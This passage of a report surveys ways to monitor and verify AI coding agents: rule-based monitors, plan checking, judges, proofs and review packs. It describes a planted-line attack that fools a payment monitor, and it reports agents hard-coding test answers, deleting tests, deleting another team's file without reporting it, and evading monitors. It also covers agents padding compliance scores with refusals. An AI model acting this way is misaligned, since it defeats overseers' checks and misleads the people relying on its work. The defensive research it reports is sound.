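which allows a transfer to payee *p* only if *p* has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. On harmless banking runs, the new rule raised an alarm 24.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the general rule about moving money. Detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for office tasks allowed emails only to people already in the user's contacts or calendar. It cut the benign firing rate from 15.2% to 10.9%, while detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

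The banking percentages come from only 25 harmless runs, of which 11 triggered the general rule and 6 triggered the new payee rule. The improvement also appeared in a larger sample of 700 harmless banking runs by many models, where the payee rule removed 75 alarms. It can't add any, because it applies only to transfers that the general rule already flags.

The remaining false alarms probably include legitimate payments to new payees. If 10 in 1,000 banking runs contained a successful attack, the payee rule would still produce about 238 false alarms and seven real ones. The general rule would produce about 436 false alarms and eight real ones.

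### One planted line

The payee rule needs a trustworthy history, but an attacker can write some of the text in that history. The script recognised account data by its format, such as the word "recipient" followed by an account number. If an attacker puts their own account number into an email in that format, the monitor will treat the account as a known payee.

Kekatos and colleagues added one such line to the records of successful attacks that the rules had caught. It reversed 94.0% of 403 alarms in banking and 99.0% of 203 in office work. The line worked equally well inside a quoted or forwarded message. An ordinary sentence that mentioned the account had no effect, because the script didn't recognise it as account data. This attack targets only the monitor, so it doesn't need to influence the agent's model any further.

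The fix was to trust a payee only if its account number was returned by a lookup the agent had made. An account number in a planted line no longer counts, because no lookup returned it. With this change, the attack reversed none of the alarms, and detection and the benign firing rate stayed the same. A test without an attacker would have found no difference between the fixed version and the original. The fix doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge a lookup or take control of the tool that answers it.

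Repositories have an additional problem, because genuine lookups often return text that strangers wrote. Suppose the date library's maintainers allow an agent to recommend a package only if its name has appeared in an earlier lookup. The attacker behind `leapday-hotfix` could write that name in an issue, and the agent would satisfy the rule by reading the issue. To prevent this, the maintainers would have to accept names only from a trusted source, such as the list of dependencies on the default branch.

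Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions that they couldn't test with these records. For example, an approval should apply to one exact payee and amount, and a payment to a new payee should require explicit confirmation. The first condition is like requiring a new approval if Ana's pull request changes after it has been approved.

### What a record needs to contain

The general rules depended on approvals, but the benchmarks gave users little chance to approve anything. Each AgentDojo run contains a single user message, so the user can't respond to what the agent proposes. STAC has longer conversations, but the researchers found an approval before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks.

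Approvals are much more common in τ-bench, whose policies require customer-service agents to get confirmation before changing data. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the customer gave explicit permission before such a change. But τ-bench includes no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks a rule would catch.

None of the three attack sets records real times either, so the researchers had to invent logs to test rules with deadlines, such as one that allows an export only within 24 hours of the user's consent. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. This confirms that MonPoly can apply such rules, but doesn't show how often they would catch an attack.

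Kekatos and colleagues list twelve fields that a record should contain for every event. GitHub's repository events cover about half of them well:

| Field | What it would record | In GitHub's repository events? |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | When the event happened | Yes, for example for pushes and reviews |
| `actor` | Who acted | Usually |
| `tool` | Which tool the agent called | No |
| `action` | What happened | Yes, such as "opened" or "dismissed" |
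| `object` | What the action affected | Yes, such as a branch or pull request |
| `recipient` | Where the data or change went | Partly: the repository or branch, but not everyone who reads a comment |
| `source` | Where the data came from | No |
| `approval_id` | Which approval allowed the action | Partly: each review has a number, but a monitor has to match it to the merge |
| `session_id` | Which agent run it belongs to | No, but a separate log for large organisations has it |
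| `state_before` | The state before the action | Yes for pushes |
| `state_after` | The state after the action | Yes for pushes |
| `trust_domain` | How far to trust the data's origin | No |

Reviews are the most useful part of this record. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, each review includes the reviewer's login, a verdict such as "APPROVED", the time and the commit. A monitor can therefore check whether Ana approved the exact commit that an agent is trying to merge. But if a program submits a review without naming a commit, GitHub attaches the review to the latest one. If an agent pushed commit 2 while Ana was reading commit 1, and a program then submitted her approval without naming a commit, GitHub would record her as approving code she hadn't seen.

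GitHub already enforces some rules about past events. For example, in projects that dismiss outdated approvals, it also dismisses an approval if the pull request's *merge base* changes after the review, as GitHub explained in 2023. The merge base is the most recent commit that the pull request's branch and its target share.

A project can have GitHub send each event to its own monitor through a *webhook*, an automatic message to a web address. GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* describes a signature that lets the monitor check that a message came from GitHub unaltered. For a push, the message includes the commits before and after the push and whether it overwrote existing history.

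However, the stream of messages has gaps. GitHub doesn't deliver any message larger than 25 MB, and it doesn't report new tags, the labels that often mark releases, if someone creates more than three at once. The field that identifies who acted sometimes contains a placeholder account called "ghost", and GitHub warns developers to allow for this in security checks. GitHub also offers an event feed that gives the time of each push, but didn't design it for real-time use.

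A webhook also reports a push or merge only after it has happened, so a monitor that relies on webhooks can alert a maintainer but can't block a merge.

Large organisations can fill in some of the missing fields. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the log records which agent session caused an event and who started the session, and owners can search the past 180 days. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (July 2026) announced that some enterprise customers could also receive the prompts, responses and tool calls of Copilot sessions. GitHub shortens records over 1 MB and marks them as incomplete, so an event missing from one of them may still have happened.

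These logs still don't label where each piece of data came from or how far to trust it. The gateway in GitHub Agentic Workflows assigns trust levels and logs the items it withholds, so a project could combine the gateway's logs with the repository events. The project would have to match the two sets of records reliably, since neither contains everything the payee rule or its repository equivalent would need.

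### What agents do after a warning

Replaying recorded runs can't show how an agent would react when a monitor blocks it, because the agent's next call is always the one it made without the monitor. A live agent might correct its mistake, give up or look for a way round the block. The replay study therefore doesn't establish whether a false alarm would make a task fail or whether detecting an attack would prevent it.

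Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested live agents. AgentLTL is a language for rules about the order of tool calls, the branches an agent should take and the values it should pass on. A developer gives each rule a weight *w*, and the agent's score for a run is

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules / total weight of all the rules).

Suppose the date library's maintainers give a weight of 4 to running the tests before opening a pull request, 3 to opening exactly one pull request and 1 to using the right title. An agent that opens one pull request with the right title but skips the tests scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. These scores are useful for comparing agents, but a high score doesn't prove that a run was safe. For example, with twenty equally weighted rules, an agent that breaks only the rule against publishing passwords scores 0.95.

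AgentLTL can also check each call before it runs, but it checks rules of the form "the agent must eventually do this" only at the end of the run.

Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models multi-step procedures with up to 50 required tool calls. They compared unaided runs with two kinds of enforcement. *Block-and-warn* stops a faulty call and explains the problem, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. *Soft-block* also stops faulty calls, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives each model's average score:

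| Model | Unaided | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models, but the stricter setting left three scoring lower than they had unaided. When a run ends early, the steps it never reached also count against the score. With the same rules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose to 0.867 when it could try again but fell to 0.530 when repeated mistakes ended the run.

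Stopping an agent halfway can also cause harm. Suppose an agent is replacing an outdated issue with a new one. It closes the old issue, and then a rule blocks it from opening the new one. The problem no longer appears in the list of open issues, even though the rule worked as written. A maintainer would need to reopen the old issue or create the new one by hand.

The procedures used made-up arithmetic tools with names like `tool_a`, so the researchers could calculate both the correct sequence and the correct answer exactly. Agents could get the answer without following the procedure perfectly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 94.4% of the time with an average score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B had an average score of 0.874 but answered correctly only 43.3% of the time.

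In a separate experiment on real code, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories, and checked whether every file path and name in the answer had appeared in a tool's output. Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly under the ordinary prompt, but none of its answers passed this check. The researchers think the models often relied on their training data. Such answers could be wrong if a project has moved its code since the model was trained.

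More answers passed when the researchers told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, but the larger models' gains were mostly refusals. A refusal names no files, so it can't break a rule against naming files the agent hasn't seen. As with the agent that never merges anything, the maintainers would need a second rule to check that the agent had answered the question.

### Checking a plan before it starts

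AgentLTL and MonPoly check actions one at a time, while *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection in which one model writes the plan as a short program, based only on the user's request. A second model reads untrusted material but can't call tools, so instructions hidden in that material can change the data it returns but can't add steps to the plan.

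CaMeLoT turns the program into a map of every path it could take, including both sides of each "if". It marks data from outside sources as untrusted and tracks it through the plan. A model checker then checks every path against the rules. If it finds a violation, CaMeLoT describes the offending path to the planning model, which can revise the plan.

Suppose an agent plans to read the hostile leap-day issue, extract the name of a suggested package and recommend it to users. If a rule forbids untrusted data in recommendations, CaMeLoT would reject the plan before the agent opened the issue, without needing the package's name, `leapday-hotfix`. But it would also reject the plan if the package were genuine, because its decision can't depend on the name.

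Unlike a monitor, CaMeLoT can check promises about the future before a run begins. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example that an agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it creates:

**AG**( create ticket → **AF**( resolve ∨ escalate ) )

Here **A** means "on every path", **G** "always", **F** "eventually" and ∨ "or". If one branch of the plan opens a ticket and ends without dealing with it, the checker finds that branch.

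The researchers wrote seven such rules for an agent that investigates security alerts, and one unsafe plan to break each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that involved untrusted data. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often real plans would break such rules.

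CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend at least partly on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a shared file. On 97 AgentDojo tasks, 22 plans failed under both systems because they didn't do what the user had asked. On the other 75 tasks, the two systems agreed on 59, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. None of the tasks contained attacks, so the 17 blocked requests were harmless. CaMeLoT's plan repair, which was mostly turned off in this test, might have made some of those plans acceptable.

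### Which rules each method can check

The following invented rules for the date library show where the two approaches differ:

| Rule | AgentLTL | CaMeLoT |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before opening a pull request | Can block the pull request | Can reject the plan |
| Open a pull request only if the tests passed | Can read the test result and block the pull request | Can't decide, because the result doesn't exist yet |
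| Add a label to every issue the agent opens | Can confirm a violation only when the run ends | Can reject a plan that leaves out the label |
| Name only files that appeared in a tool's output | Can check the finished answer | Can't decide, because it doesn't know the answer |

CaMeLoT can't determine whether the plan follows the second rule, even if the plan says "if the tests pass, open a pull request". Its map includes both branches but leaves out the condition that determines which one runs, so it has to treat opening the pull request after a failed test as possible.

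CaMeLoT also needs a complete plan, so it suits predictable jobs. An agent that prepares a release could plan to update the version number, run the tests and draft the release notes. An agent looking for the cause of the leap-day crash can't plan the whole repair in advance, but a monitor can check each step as the agent works. The maintainers could combine the two by checking the plan for a release in advance and then monitoring its test results and approvals.

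None of these experiments shows how often the rules would work in repository maintenance. AgentDojo's agents handle money, messages and bookings, and even in AgentLTL's test on real code, the agent only answered questions about the code. A general list of risky actions would probably produce many false alarms in a repository, because its keywords include "write", "update" and "publish". Like the banking agents, a coding agent uses tools that match these keywords for much of its ordinary work.

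Maintainers could use the replay method to test their own rules before letting them block anything. Speed and memory shouldn't be obstacles, since MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second and used no more than 14 MB of memory. Showing that a rule rarely interrupts harmless work would take longer, because maintainers would need more than 400 harmless runs without an alarm to be reasonably confident that the rule fires on fewer than 0.7% of harmless runs.

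## How is a proposed code change judged, and by whom?

An agent can run the tests, wait for approval and stay within its permissions, and still write code that doesn't work. Checking the agent's actions against rules can't reveal this, so the maintainers also have to judge the code.

### What each check establishes

Suppose an agent "fixes" the leap-day crash by catching the error and moving on to the next day. The date library no longer crashes, but it now prints 29 February 2028 as "1 March 2028". The maintainers could check this change in several ways:

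| Check | What a pass establishes | Would it catch this mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The program's parts fit together well enough to run | No |
| Tests | The code gives the expected results on particular inputs | Only if a test checks the printed date |
| Static analysis | The code has none of the faults that the analyser can recognise | Probably not |
| Model judge | A model thinks the change does what the issue asks | Perhaps |
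| Selection among candidates | This patch scored higher than the alternatives | Only if a correct patch is among them and scores higher |
| Formal proof | The code meets a written specification on every input | Yes, if the specification requires the right date |

*Static analysis* examines code without running it, so it can find mistakes in parts of a program that no test reaches. It typically catches mistakes such as using a variable before it has a value or building a database query from untrusted input. It would not flag code that prints "1 March" when that date is wrong, because nothing in the code's form shows the error. A model judge can compare the change with the issue and may detect that the date is not the one the user wanted, but the same model might give a different verdict if run again.

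Tests are the usual standard of success in research on coding agents. In *SWE-bench*, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, an agent succeeds if its patch passes the project's tests. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that rechecked such successes. In one, 29.6% of plausible-looking fixes were wrong or broke something else. In another, a manual audit lowered GPT-4's share of solved issues from 12.47% to 3.97%.

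Newer models score far higher than GPT-4, but their scores are also hard to interpret because the models may have been trained on the test problems or their solutions. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have checked for clarity, has been public since 2024. OpenAI, which helped create the set, now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Some agents pass a test without solving the problem it was meant to check. An agent could make the date library print the right text only for the exact date in the test, or delete the test. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a measure of success without achieving what it is supposed to measure. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, modern agents often do both.

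The habit often comes from training, because a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it by any available means. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that evaluates the result. In 72% of cheating cases, the model's written reasoning included an explanation of the shortcut, often as if it were a legitimate way to solve the problem.

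In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

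The table combines figures from the tracker with others from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
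| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, isn't negligible. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. At 0.8%, an agent with ten opportunities a day would cheat about 29 times a year.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on it, at 11%, and the next model cheated 39% of the time. Both benchmarks suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, but the date library's maintainers can't use either one to predict how often an agent will cheat on their code.

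Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that developers can sometimes manage cheating with guardrails such as the instruction "Do your own work". But MIRI notes that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning.

An agent can also look up an answer that it is supposed to work out. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls this *solution contamination* and found cases of it in SWE-bench Verified. It inflates the benchmark score, although finding an existing fix would usually be good work in a real project.

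In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to catch agents cheating on programming problems: keeping some tests hidden from the agent, asking a language model to judge the solution, and checking whether the agent had edited the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. That may not hold for a large repository, where a judge has to understand far more than one short program.

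A judge can also stop being useful if developers train a model against it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor finds can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, much as Google's accidental penalty taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent cheating that the monitors had missed.

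The date library's maintainers don't control how a model is trained, but they can run the tests from the default branch against the agent's code, so that deleting or weakening a test on the agent's branch has no effect. They would still need to review any change to a test separately, since some tests are wrong.

### Spotify's verifiers and judge

Spotify uses agents to make changes across thousands of software components. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, an agent that produces no pull request is only a minor annoyance. A pull request that fails CI is worse, because an engineer has to decide whether to rescue half-broken code. The company worries most about pull requests that pass CI and do the wrong thing, since reviewers struggle to spot these among so many changes.

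The agent has a single tool for checking its work, with several verifiers behind it. Each verifier starts automatically when it detects its type of project. For example, a `pom.xml` file in the main folder starts the verifier for Maven, a Java build system. The agent has no information about which verifiers exist or how they work. It receives a very short message after a success and only the most relevant errors after a failure, which leaves more of the model's limited context window for the task.

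The agent can call this tool at any time, and the system also runs every relevant verifier before it opens a pull request. If one fails, the pull request doesn't open and the user gets an error message. The verifiers check formatting, building and testing. They run only on one common type of Linux server, so they can't yet check Spotify's iPhone apps.

Some agents passed these checks but did things nobody asked for, such as restructuring code or disabling *flaky* tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others. Spotify therefore added a language model as a judge. After the other verifiers finish, the judge receives the original prompt and the diff and can veto the change.

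Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected its course in half of the vetoed sessions, and the other half ended without an acceptable change.

These figures describe what the judge did but not how often it was right, and Spotify hadn't yet evaluated the judge when it published them. Some vetoes may have blocked good changes, and an agent that "recovers" has satisfied the judge but may still have written incorrect code. The judge's verdict also depends on the prompt. If someone asked the agent only to stop the leap-day crash, a judge could reasonably accept the version that prints "1 March".

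### Choosing the best of sixteen attempts

A developer can have the agent try the task many times and select the best result instead of correcting one attempt. Several open-source coding agents do this with a four-stage procedure. A separate language model reads every attempt, scores it without running any code, and keeps the top half. The project's existing tests, and then tests written by another model, eliminate more attempts. The procedure then uses the first-stage scores to choose among those that remain.

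Checking in this way can use more tokens than the work itself. With the agent DeepSWE-Preview, 16 attempts at one issue use about 850,000 tokens, and choosing among them uses about 1,050,000. The first stage of choosing accounts for most of that second figure, because the scoring model has to read 16 long runs from start to finish.

Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, replace the first stage with a calculation. As a model reads and writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*. LatentSift saves these while the agent works, so no second model has to read the run. It compares them with saved states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 unsuccessful runs on other repositories. For each step *t* of a new attempt, it calculates

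*m*<sub>*t*</sub> = *d*<sub>fail</sub> − *d*<sub>success</sub>,

where *d*<sub>fail</sub> is the distance to the nearest state from an unsuccessful run and *d*<sub>success</sub> the distance to the nearest state from a successful one. A positive margin means that the step looks more like success. The score for the whole attempt is a weighted average:

*q* = Σ *t* *m*<sub>*t*</sub> / Σ *t*

Each step's margin is multiplied by the step's number, counting from zero, so later steps count for more. If three steps have margins of −1, 0.5 and 2, then *q* = (0 × −1 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 1.5. The first step's negative margin has no effect, which makes sense if the agent has since learned from an error message.

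LatentSift calculates *q* separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results they return. It ranks the attempts on each and gives every attempt the lowest of its three ranks, so good reasoning can't make up for suspicious tool calls. It then averages that rank with the one from a small scoring model trained on the same runs, and keeps the top half of the attempts.

Han and colleagues tested three agents on SWE-bench Verified, with 16 attempts at each issue. The table compares LatentSift with the verifier that each agent's standard procedure uses:

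| Agent | Issues solved, standard → LatentSift | Tokens for checking each issue, standard → LatentSift |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 59.26% → 60.06% | 1,035,000 → 392,000 |
| R2EGym | 46.56% → 47.73% | 600,000 → 305,000 |
| CWM | 54.21% → 54.21% | 930,000 → 467,000 |

The savings are large, but the gains in quality are small. For DeepSWE, the improvement is four more issues solved out of 500. R2EGym did better with a language-model verifier made for DeepSWE than with LatentSift, solving 49.70%, but the verifier used about twice as many tokens. Keeping the attempts with the fewest steps solved 47.60% on R2EGym, almost the same as LatentSift, and 58.39% on DeepSWE, which was worse than LatentSift.

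LatentSift needs access to a model's hidden states, so it works with open models but not with those available only through a company's service. Han and colleagues tested it only on Python projects. Choosing among attempts also can't help if every attempt is wrong, and in the best of these results about 40% of the issues remained unsolved.

### What a proof covers

Even a good set of tests covers only some inputs. Suppose the date library has a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and its tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2028. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes them all, but wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The maintainers could instead write the calendar's actual rule as a specification:

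leap(*y*) ⇔ (4 ∣ *y* ∧ 100 ∤ *y*) ∨ 400 ∣ *y*

Here ∣ means "divides" and ∤ means "doesn't divide". A proof in a language such as Lean would cover every year. The faulty function can't have such a proof, because 1900 is a counterexample. An agent also can't pass by hard-coding answers, because there is no list of test cases to memorise.

The agent could still exploit a weak specification. If the maintainers wrote "leap(*y*) ⇔ 4 ∣ *y*", Lean would accept a proof of the faulty function. The property "the library never crashes" is easy to state and useful for almost any program, but the version that prints "1 March" satisfies it. To exclude that version, the maintainers could require that reading a printed date back in always returns the original date:

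read(print(*d*)) = *d* for every valid date *d*

This rule would still allow some mistakes. If the library swapped the names of January and February both when printing and when reading, printing a date and reading it back would still return the original date, but users would see the wrong month.

Writing the specification may be harder for a model than writing the code. In Bhat and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B without verifiers scored less than half as well on Verina's specifications as on its coding tasks. If the same agent writes both, a misunderstanding of the issue can end up in both, and the proof will still succeed. A person therefore needs to read the specification, but that is much less to check than the whole program.

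Some of what maintainers want has no obvious specification. They may care whether the code is readable or whether a new feature is worth supporting for years, and a proof can't settle either question.

### Verifying the plan behind the code

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check the workflow that an agent follows, such as "find the cause, fix it, verify the fix", while ordinary tests check the resulting code. Lean4Agent works in three layers.

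The first layer checks the workflow's structure, much as a compiler checks a program. For example, it rejects a workflow if a step needs a value that no earlier step has produced.

In the second layer, a language model gives each step *preconditions*, which must hold before the step, and *postconditions*, which should hold after it. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. In one software workflow, the step that verified a fix needed evidence from the step that made it, but each step ran without access to the previous conversation. The instructions mentioned the evidence repeatedly, so a human reader might easily have missed the error.

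The proof depends on an assumption about the model. If Π is everything known before a step and Π′ everything known after it, Lean4Agent assumes that

if Π satisfies the preconditions, the model can produce a Π′ that satisfies the postconditions.

Verifying a workflow that has a step called "fix the bug" assumes that the model can fix the bug, which is what a reviewer wants to find out. Verification therefore shows only that the workflow's steps fit together. The third layer checks after a run whether the steps succeeded, using Lean where it can and otherwise Python programs or a model judge.

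To test the approach, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. For the software tests, they chose three at random that passed the second layer and three that failed it. Five models used these on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems that would typically take a human engineer more than an hour. The last column adds a step called LeanEvolve, which revises a verified workflow after a failure and tries the same problem again:

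| Model | Workflows that failed verification | Workflows that passed | Passed, then revised with LeanEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.00% | 62.67% | 70.67% |
| GLM-5 | 50.67% | 58.00% | 62.67% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.00% | 61.33% | 70.00% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32.67% | 60.00% | 65.33% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 38.00% | 49.33% | 60.00% |

Workflows that passed verification solved 14.8 percentage points more problems on average than those that did not (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 19.6). But the comparison covers only six workflows, and the ones that passed also tended to have better retry loops, so better overall design may explain part of the gap. Verification could still be a low-effort way to choose among workflows before running any of them.

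LeanEvolve added another 7.47 points on average. Some of that gain probably comes from giving the agent a second attempt with error messages from the first. In one case, the agent treated a fix as verified even though tests were still failing. The third layer traced the failure to that step, LeanEvolve rewrote the instruction to require the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded.

The model that writes the conditions also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors, or about 2.5%. Correcting these didn't change whether any workflow passed.

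### How often developers merge agents' work

After these checks, someone still has to decide whether the change belongs in the project. Hassan and colleagues cite an early study in which developers eventually merged 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code. More than half of the merged pull requests went in without further changes. Common tasks included restructuring code, writing documentation and adding tests.

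*Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) draws on a study with less favourable results, covering 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents. The agents submitted code much faster than people did, but developers accepted their pull requests less often than people's, and the agents made smaller changes to the code's structure. These results date from 2025, before the latest models and before agents' pull requests multiplied on GitHub.

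Both findings can be true. A developer who works closely with Claude Code can discard bad attempts before opening a pull request, while an agent that works alone submits whatever it has produced. Merge rates also depend on which tasks people give the agent, as Microsoft's .NET team warned about its own figures.

Merge decisions don't always reflect code quality. A busy maintainer may accept a mediocre fix, or reject a correct one because the project doesn't need it. Reviewers can also hide an agent's weaknesses by correcting them. Hassan and colleagues describe a study of 4,550 agent pull requests in which agents handled *logging*, the messages a program records about its own operation, inconsistently, and people often fixed the problems during review and integration. A merge rate counts such a change as a success but leaves out the repair work.

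Reviewing agents' pull requests can take longer than writing the instructions for them. In an example from Hassan and colleagues, a developer spends about an hour and a half writing instructions for seven tasks, and agents respond with 28 pull requests, four for each task. If the developer needs 15 minutes to read each one, choosing among them takes seven hours.

### What a reviewer should read

Hassan and colleagues propose that an agent submit a *Merge-Readiness Pack*, a structured bundle of evidence, so that a reviewer doesn't have to start from the raw code. The pack covers five criteria, shown here with invented examples for the leap-day fix:

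| Criterion | Evidence in the pack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional completeness | How the change behaves in realistic situations | The text printed for 29 February in several years |
| Sound verification | The agent's test plan and new tests, along with the results | Tests for 1900 and 2000 as well as 2028 |
| Good engineering practice | Reports from static analysis and style checks | No second copy of the calendar code |
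| Clear rationale | A short summary of the approach and its trade-offs | Why the agent corrected the calculation instead of catching the error |
| Full auditability | The exact instructions, tools and run record | Links that let a maintainer repeat the tests |

The reviewer reads a summary first and opens the detailed logs only where something looks doubtful. Before submitting the pack, the agent checks its own work against the same criteria. It uses test results and other outside evidence because models are unreliable at correcting themselves without such help. Hassan and colleagues stress that a complete pack prepares a change for human review but doesn't establish that the change is correct.

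In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue that people can't inspect everything agents produce and will tire if they try. They say reviewers should instead examine selected evidence and judge whether it justifies relying on the result. This evidence would cover the agent's main decisions and assumptions, and whether it honestly reported its uncertainty.

The difficulty is deciding who selects the evidence. If an agent misread the leap-day issue, it will probably explain the wrong fix clearly and confidently in its summary. In Anthropic's incidents, a monitor missed most of Mythos 5's harmful actions because it treated the model's account of its surroundings as true. The maintainers can reduce this risk by having a separate job run the tests and add the results to the pack, so the agent can't alter or omit them.

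Maintainers can also read a random sample of changes in full. Suppose 5% of changes contain a fault that their packs don't reveal but that a maintainer would recognise on sight. If a maintainer reads 20 changes at random, the chance of finding at least one such fault is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The sample wouldn't catch most of the faulty changes, but finding one would show the maintainers that their packs miss some faults.

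Aleti and colleagues also want review to continue after the merge. Agents would monitor the running software for errors, unusual resource use and signs of attack, and developers would treat all released code as provisional. This suits a website, whose owner can watch it and replace a faulty version within minutes. The date library runs on other people's computers, where its maintainers can't observe it, and they may be unable to withdraw a published version, so they have to find more of the faults before release.

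### Should agents approve agents' work?

If agents write code faster than people can read it, review limits how much a project gains from them. A reviewing agent doesn't get tired and can examine every line of every change within minutes. It could handle the many small updates that people now approve with barely a glance, and it may well review them more carefully than the people it replaces.

But the author and the reviewer may make the same mistakes, particularly if both use the same model. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are wrong and a second agent catches 80% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, 2% of all changes will be wrong and still get approved. But if half of the wrong changes come from misunderstandings that both agents share, the reviewer will miss all of those and catch 80% of the rest, so 6% of all changes will be wrong and still get approved.

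A project can try to reduce this overlap by using a different company's model as the reviewer. It can also withhold the author's explanation, so the reviewer must infer from the issue what the code should do. Neither step guarantees independence, because different models learn from much of the same public code. A hostile issue might also manipulate both agents, as with GitHub's threat detector.

Letting an agent block a change is less dangerous than letting it approve one. Spotify's judge can stop a pull request from opening. If it blocks one by mistake, someone loses time, but no faulty code enters the product. If an agent's approval is enough for a merge, a mistake can reach users before any person has read the code.

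The date library's maintainers could let an agent approve spelling corrections in the documentation, which are easy to reverse, and keep releases and security-sensitive code for people. They would have to write this distinction into their rules, because the merge rule requires approval from a maintainer *m* who isn't the author but doesn't require *m* to be human. If the project gave a reviewing agent a maintainer's role, its approval of another agent's work would satisfy the rule. The maintainers should also check whether the default branch's settings count an agent's review towards the required number of approvals, since this could remove the only human decision without anyone noticing.

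### Who is the author, and who is accountable?

GitHub's records only partly show who wrote a change. Copilot's coding agent works under its own login, but a developer who runs an agent on their own computer can commit the result under their own name. Very few of the Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus identified came from Claude's own account.

Some rules require a second person to approve a change. According to GitHub's documentation, if Ana asks Copilot's coding agent for a pull request, someone else has to give the required approval. The same is true if she runs Claude Code on her laptop and commits the code under her own name, because she then counts as the author. The date library's merge rule is weaker. It only checks that the approver isn't the recorded author, so it would accept Ana's approval of a fix that she had asked Copilot to write. The maintainers could correct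 this by recording who requested each change and rejecting that person's approval too.

Aleti and colleagues define accountability as being able to justify decisions to the people those decisions affect, with responsibility clearly assigned and enforceable. An agent can supply a justification, but the project can't hold the agent responsible in any way that matters to users. Alenezi concludes that engineers remain accountable for what they specify, evaluate and integrate, even when they wrote none of the code.

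Hassan and colleagues would make this visible by having a person answer each Merge-Readiness Pack with a *Version Controlled Resolution*, a permanent record of the decision. The record would link the instructions, the evidence and the person who accepted the change, so it would show more than an "approved" label does. If the leap-day fix later proved wrong, the maintainers could check whether Ana had seen the test for 1900 and accepted a gap, or whether it was missing from the pack.

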